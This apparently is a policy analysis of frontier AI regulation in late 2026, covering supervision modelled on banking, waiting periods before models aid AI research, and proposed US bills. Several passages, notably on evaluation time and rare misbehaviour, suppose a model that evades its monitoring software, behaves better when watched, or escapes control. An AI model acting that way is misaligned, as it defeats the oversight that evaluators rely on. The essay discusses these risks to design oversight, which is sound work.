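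Rules on how a technology is used can be far too broad. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Supporters of continuous inspection prefer to compare AI with banking rather than with pharmaceuticals. Once a drug company has shipped a batch of pills, nothing it does is likely to make them more dangerous. But a bank's products depend on how well its managers run it from day to day, and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. AI services resemble the bank's products because their developers keep running and changing them. Some dangers also lie outside any one model. For example, a thief could steal a research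 method, or a company could run dozens of small models together, none of which would meet a compute threshold alone.

This approach makes the company the stable unit that Carpenter and Ezell could not find in frontier AI. A spending test also eases the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, because officials can estimate a company's spending before they know anything about its unreleased models. It would also cover a company that could escape most of California's law because it uses its models only internally and has almost no revenue.

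Spending is still a proxy, and a company that copied other people's methods might build a dangerous model for well under $1 billion. Better methods also lower the cost every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to adjust the spending threshold, but expect them to do so much less often than they would with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the law should require of the companies it covers.

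### Following a company all year

Banking regulators learn what banks are doing through continuous supervision, in which the same officials follow one bank throughout the year. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors can also question staff and demand almost any document, and they decide what to look into next. They mostly check whether the bank manages its risks well, and they examine a particular risk in depth when something looks wrong.

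An AI supervisor with similar powers could read the logs of a company's agents, the records of its training runs and the alerts from its monitoring software. In the invented California example, it could have learned within days instead of months that staff had let a model start training runs without approval.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same comparison in September, citing bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called these evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

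The comparison with banks is limited because supervisors can check a bank's capital against a required minimum, but there is no agreed numerical measure of how close a model is to escaping control. Supervision also takes many people. Teams of 15 at six AI companies would total 90 staff, more than twice as many as worked on AI safety at the EU's AI Office before its enforcement powers took effect.

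### What officials could learn and stop

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government could block releases, training runs and internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk.

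The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post, concluded that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI does say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But until somebody specifies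 in advance how much monitoring is enough, a company can decide that whatever it has is sufficient.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is already in effect. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

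*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Congress's three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What officials or evaluators would learn | What they could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Companies' risk assessments, results of mandatory tests, and what embedded evaluators see | Dangerous releases, training and internal use; use of a new model in AI research for 60 to 90 days | Proposal; Anthropic has admitted evaluators and adopted a 14-day wait |
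| OpenAI's capability limits | Perplexity scores and evidence of safeguards | Progress past a limit without adequate safeguards, if companies agreed | Proposal, with no first limit |
| White House Accord | Findings of internal and outside auditors | Nothing by legal force | Signed and voluntary; companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by independent organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not passed |
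| MONITOR Act | Evaluations by independent organisations | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Bill, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators inside companies, before internal or outside use | Dangerous releases, growth in capability beyond a set rate, and research with too little human oversight | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their draft would let a Commerce Department centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

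A limit on growth in capability would be hard to enforce because the growth is hard to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup changed a great deal with its assumptions, so a company accused of improving its models at more than twice the old pace could cite a credible calculation showing that it had not. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the position of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei puts more weight on blocking models that reach certain capabilities before safety has caught up.

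The proposals also differ on when developers should pay for harm. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and also wants regulation. Shavell's model supports combining liability with regulation, but doesn't support any particular standard of fault.

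None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a quick change from September, when Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

### The waiting period

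Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. During the wait, staff could use the new model for any other work, including safety research, and could continue capability research with older models.

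Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between finishing training a model and using it for capability research. If it finished training a model on 1 January 2027, the wait would end on 15 January. A 60-day wait would end on 2 March and a 90-day wait on 1 April.

A wait delays progress by much less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes researchers 3 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one makes them 3.5 times as fast (the figures are invented). The time lost is

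delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

60 × (1 − 3/3.5) ≈ 8.6 days

A 14-day wait would delay research by 2 days. If the new model instead made researchers twice as fast as the old one did, the 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days. The rule therefore delays research most when models improve in big jumps, which is when outsiders most need time to examine them. Each new generation of models adds another delay.

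Two groups have estimated the total using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. Lifland gives the project's figures for the first two milestones below, and those for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
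|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

These estimates are very uncertain. Both groups used the same model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimates. The AI Futures Project also assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, 126 days is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

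Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this estimate is somewhat low. Much of the lost time can be made up because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

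Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a competitor while barely changing when the industry reaches a dangerous level of capability.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate a 14-day wait seemed, and assumed that self-improving AI might need only six more generations to reach critical capabilities. Six such waits total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each one. California senators have since proposed a blunter measure, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, in bills they introduced on 7 December, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark'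 AI bills* (2026).

### What evaluators could do with the time

The wait is also meant to let evaluators examine a model before it has any influence on its successor. In two weeks they could run automated tests of its knowledge of hacking and biology, read samples of what it did during training, and check whether it behaves differently when it appears to detect that it is being tested. They would have little time to investigate anything odd. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. It covered the company's pace of progress rather than one model, but it suggests how long a careful outside investigation takes.

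Rare misbehaviour also takes time to find. Suppose a model tries to evade its monitoring software once in every 50,000 tasks, and evaluators can review 2,000 tasks a day. They have about a 43 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt in 14 days, 91 percent in 60 days and 97 percent in 90 days. These illustrative figures hold only if the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If it behaves better when watched, extending the review helps less.

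Someone must also be able to act on what the evaluators find. Under Amodei's proposal, the agency could do so by extending the wait, whereas Anthropic's experiment lets the company decide how to respond.

Evaluators would also have to check that the company was observing the wait by looking at which models its research teams had used and for what. Some projects would be hard to classify. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful for research, so a company could accurately call the project safety work even though it would also speed up research.

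### When training never stops

A company that retrains its internal models every week may have no obvious date on which a waiting period should start. If each version is only slightly better than the last, none has "significantly greater" capabilities, so the company could use each one for research immediately and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its waiting period, a fix that also works for small updates to a product.

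A rolling rule could allow a company to use only versions that are at least 60 days old for capability research. This would be simpler because nobody would have to decide which version counts as new. But with weekly updates, eight or nine versions would be waiting at any time, and evaluators could not examine each for 60 days. They would have to choose which to study closely, much as bank supervisors choose which transactions to examine.

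Full continual learning would make even the rolling rule difficult to apply, because a model would be changing while it helped with research. The company could freeze a copy and use only that for research, but the copy would lack whatever the live version had learned since.

The company could also improve the agent software around an old model during the wait. A wait that applied only to new weights would not cover such gains, like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. A rule could count a large change to the agent software as a new system, but officials would again have to define "large".

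### Releasing the model during the wait

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Customers would find faults that a small team of evaluators would miss, and governments would see what AI can do at about the same time as its developers.

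Patel's rule would require a company to release a model before using it for AI research. Without the rule, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Preparing a model for release takes work, such as building filters and making it good at things customers want, and this work does not help a company automate its research. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first may decide that selling its current model is not worth the effort. The rule would give such a company a reason to prepare the model for release.

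The main objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user could eventually get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor, so a company that cannot control a model well enough for public use should not trust it to build the next one. Patel would also let the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their work while American companies waited.

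Patel's reply is convincing about models that might act against their developer, but less convincing about criminals who might misuse them. A company's researchers are few, known to their employer and unlikely to spend weeks trying to extract a recipe for a pathogen, but somebody among hundreds of millions of customers will. A model that is reasonably safe inside the company could therefore be dangerous once the public can use it. Anthropic has paused some model launches, and under Patel's rule such a pause would also stop it from using those models in capability research. That may be what Patel wants, but it would give a company a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready. Requiring access for a few hundred vetted outside researchers would carry less risk, though it would do less to inform the public.

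### Whether agencies can keep up

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has long argued that technology changes faster than legislators and agencies can respond. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Thierer, Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Huddleston Skees recommended addressing this with "soft law", such as voluntary standards, official guidance and agreements between companies and officials. These lack full legal force, so the parties can revise them quickly, whereas a binding rule may be out of date when it takes effect and still be hard to repeal.

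Recent experience gives this argument some support. Companies have about three months between signing the Accord and the deadline for hiring outside auditors. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar complaint in June, writing that policy "moves very slowly". The White House also prefers cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

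Soft law is weak because a company can decline the part that would burden it most. Anthropic volunteered for METR's study and then dropped the check on how it divides its computing power. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies made this argument to Senate leaders in September, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asking for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), who sponsors the MONITOR Act, cites social media as an earlier case in which Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

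Thierer's argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, which agencies often need years to write. Continuous supervision depends less on such rules. Congress would pass one law giving officials access and the power to ask questions, which they could change every week. Officials would still need to understand the answers, so the agency's speed would depend more on whom it could hire than on how fast it could write rules.

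### Secret standards and established companies

A flexible regulator can also be unpredictable. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. If officials keep their criteria secret, companies learn what passes by submitting models. A company that has been through ten reviews knows which tests officials run and whom to contact, while a new competitor might spend a year building a model and then fail a test it didn't know existed.

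Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so undeveloped, but still prefers that the government make them. But there are good reasons to keep test questions secret. Questions about biological weapons could help criminals, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. An agency could publish the standard and keep the questions confidential, as school examiners do.

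Established companies can also gain by helping to write the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it even harder, legally, to block a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei was proposing that the government have the power to block releases and internal use. A spending trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would at least spare new companies the cost of compliance until they were large, but a company that had just passed the threshold could then face rules its rivals had helped to write.

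### Inspectors who get too close

Supervisors who spend years inside one company may come to see things its way, or hope that it will hire them, since AI companies can pay far more than a government. Economists call this regulatory capture, and continuous supervision increases the risk because supervisors have so much discretion.

Even independent supervisors may not act on what they know. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

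The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors between sites and have others check their work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. Rotation would be more disruptive for AI, because an inspector may need months to understand how a company trains its models. Automatic consequences would help when inspectors fail to act. For example, the law could extend a model's waiting period until the company had resolved every serious warning. Inspectors would then have to justify closing a warning, instead of having to justify acting on it.

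Who employs the inspectors matters too. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations. Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient.

### Competition with China

Any limit on American companies raises the question of what Chinese companies will do in the meantime. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei as saying that the United States can slow China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips to protect that lead.

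Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same American lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China refused, the project would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

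The disagreement is mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If solving it takes another year or so, a lead over China could provide enough time. If it takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and a waiting period in one country adds only a little time. The proposed waits are short in either case. A 60-day rule that delayed superintelligence by about four months would be dangerous to American interests unless the lead were longer than that.

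Some precautions also protect a lead over rivals. Anthropic postponed its training run partly to make the model's weights harder to steal, and a successful theft could give a rival months of progress in a day. Inspectors inside a company could check both its models and its defences against theft. An international agreement would need similar access, because neither country could confirm that the other was waiting unless it had some way to see what the other's laboratories were training.
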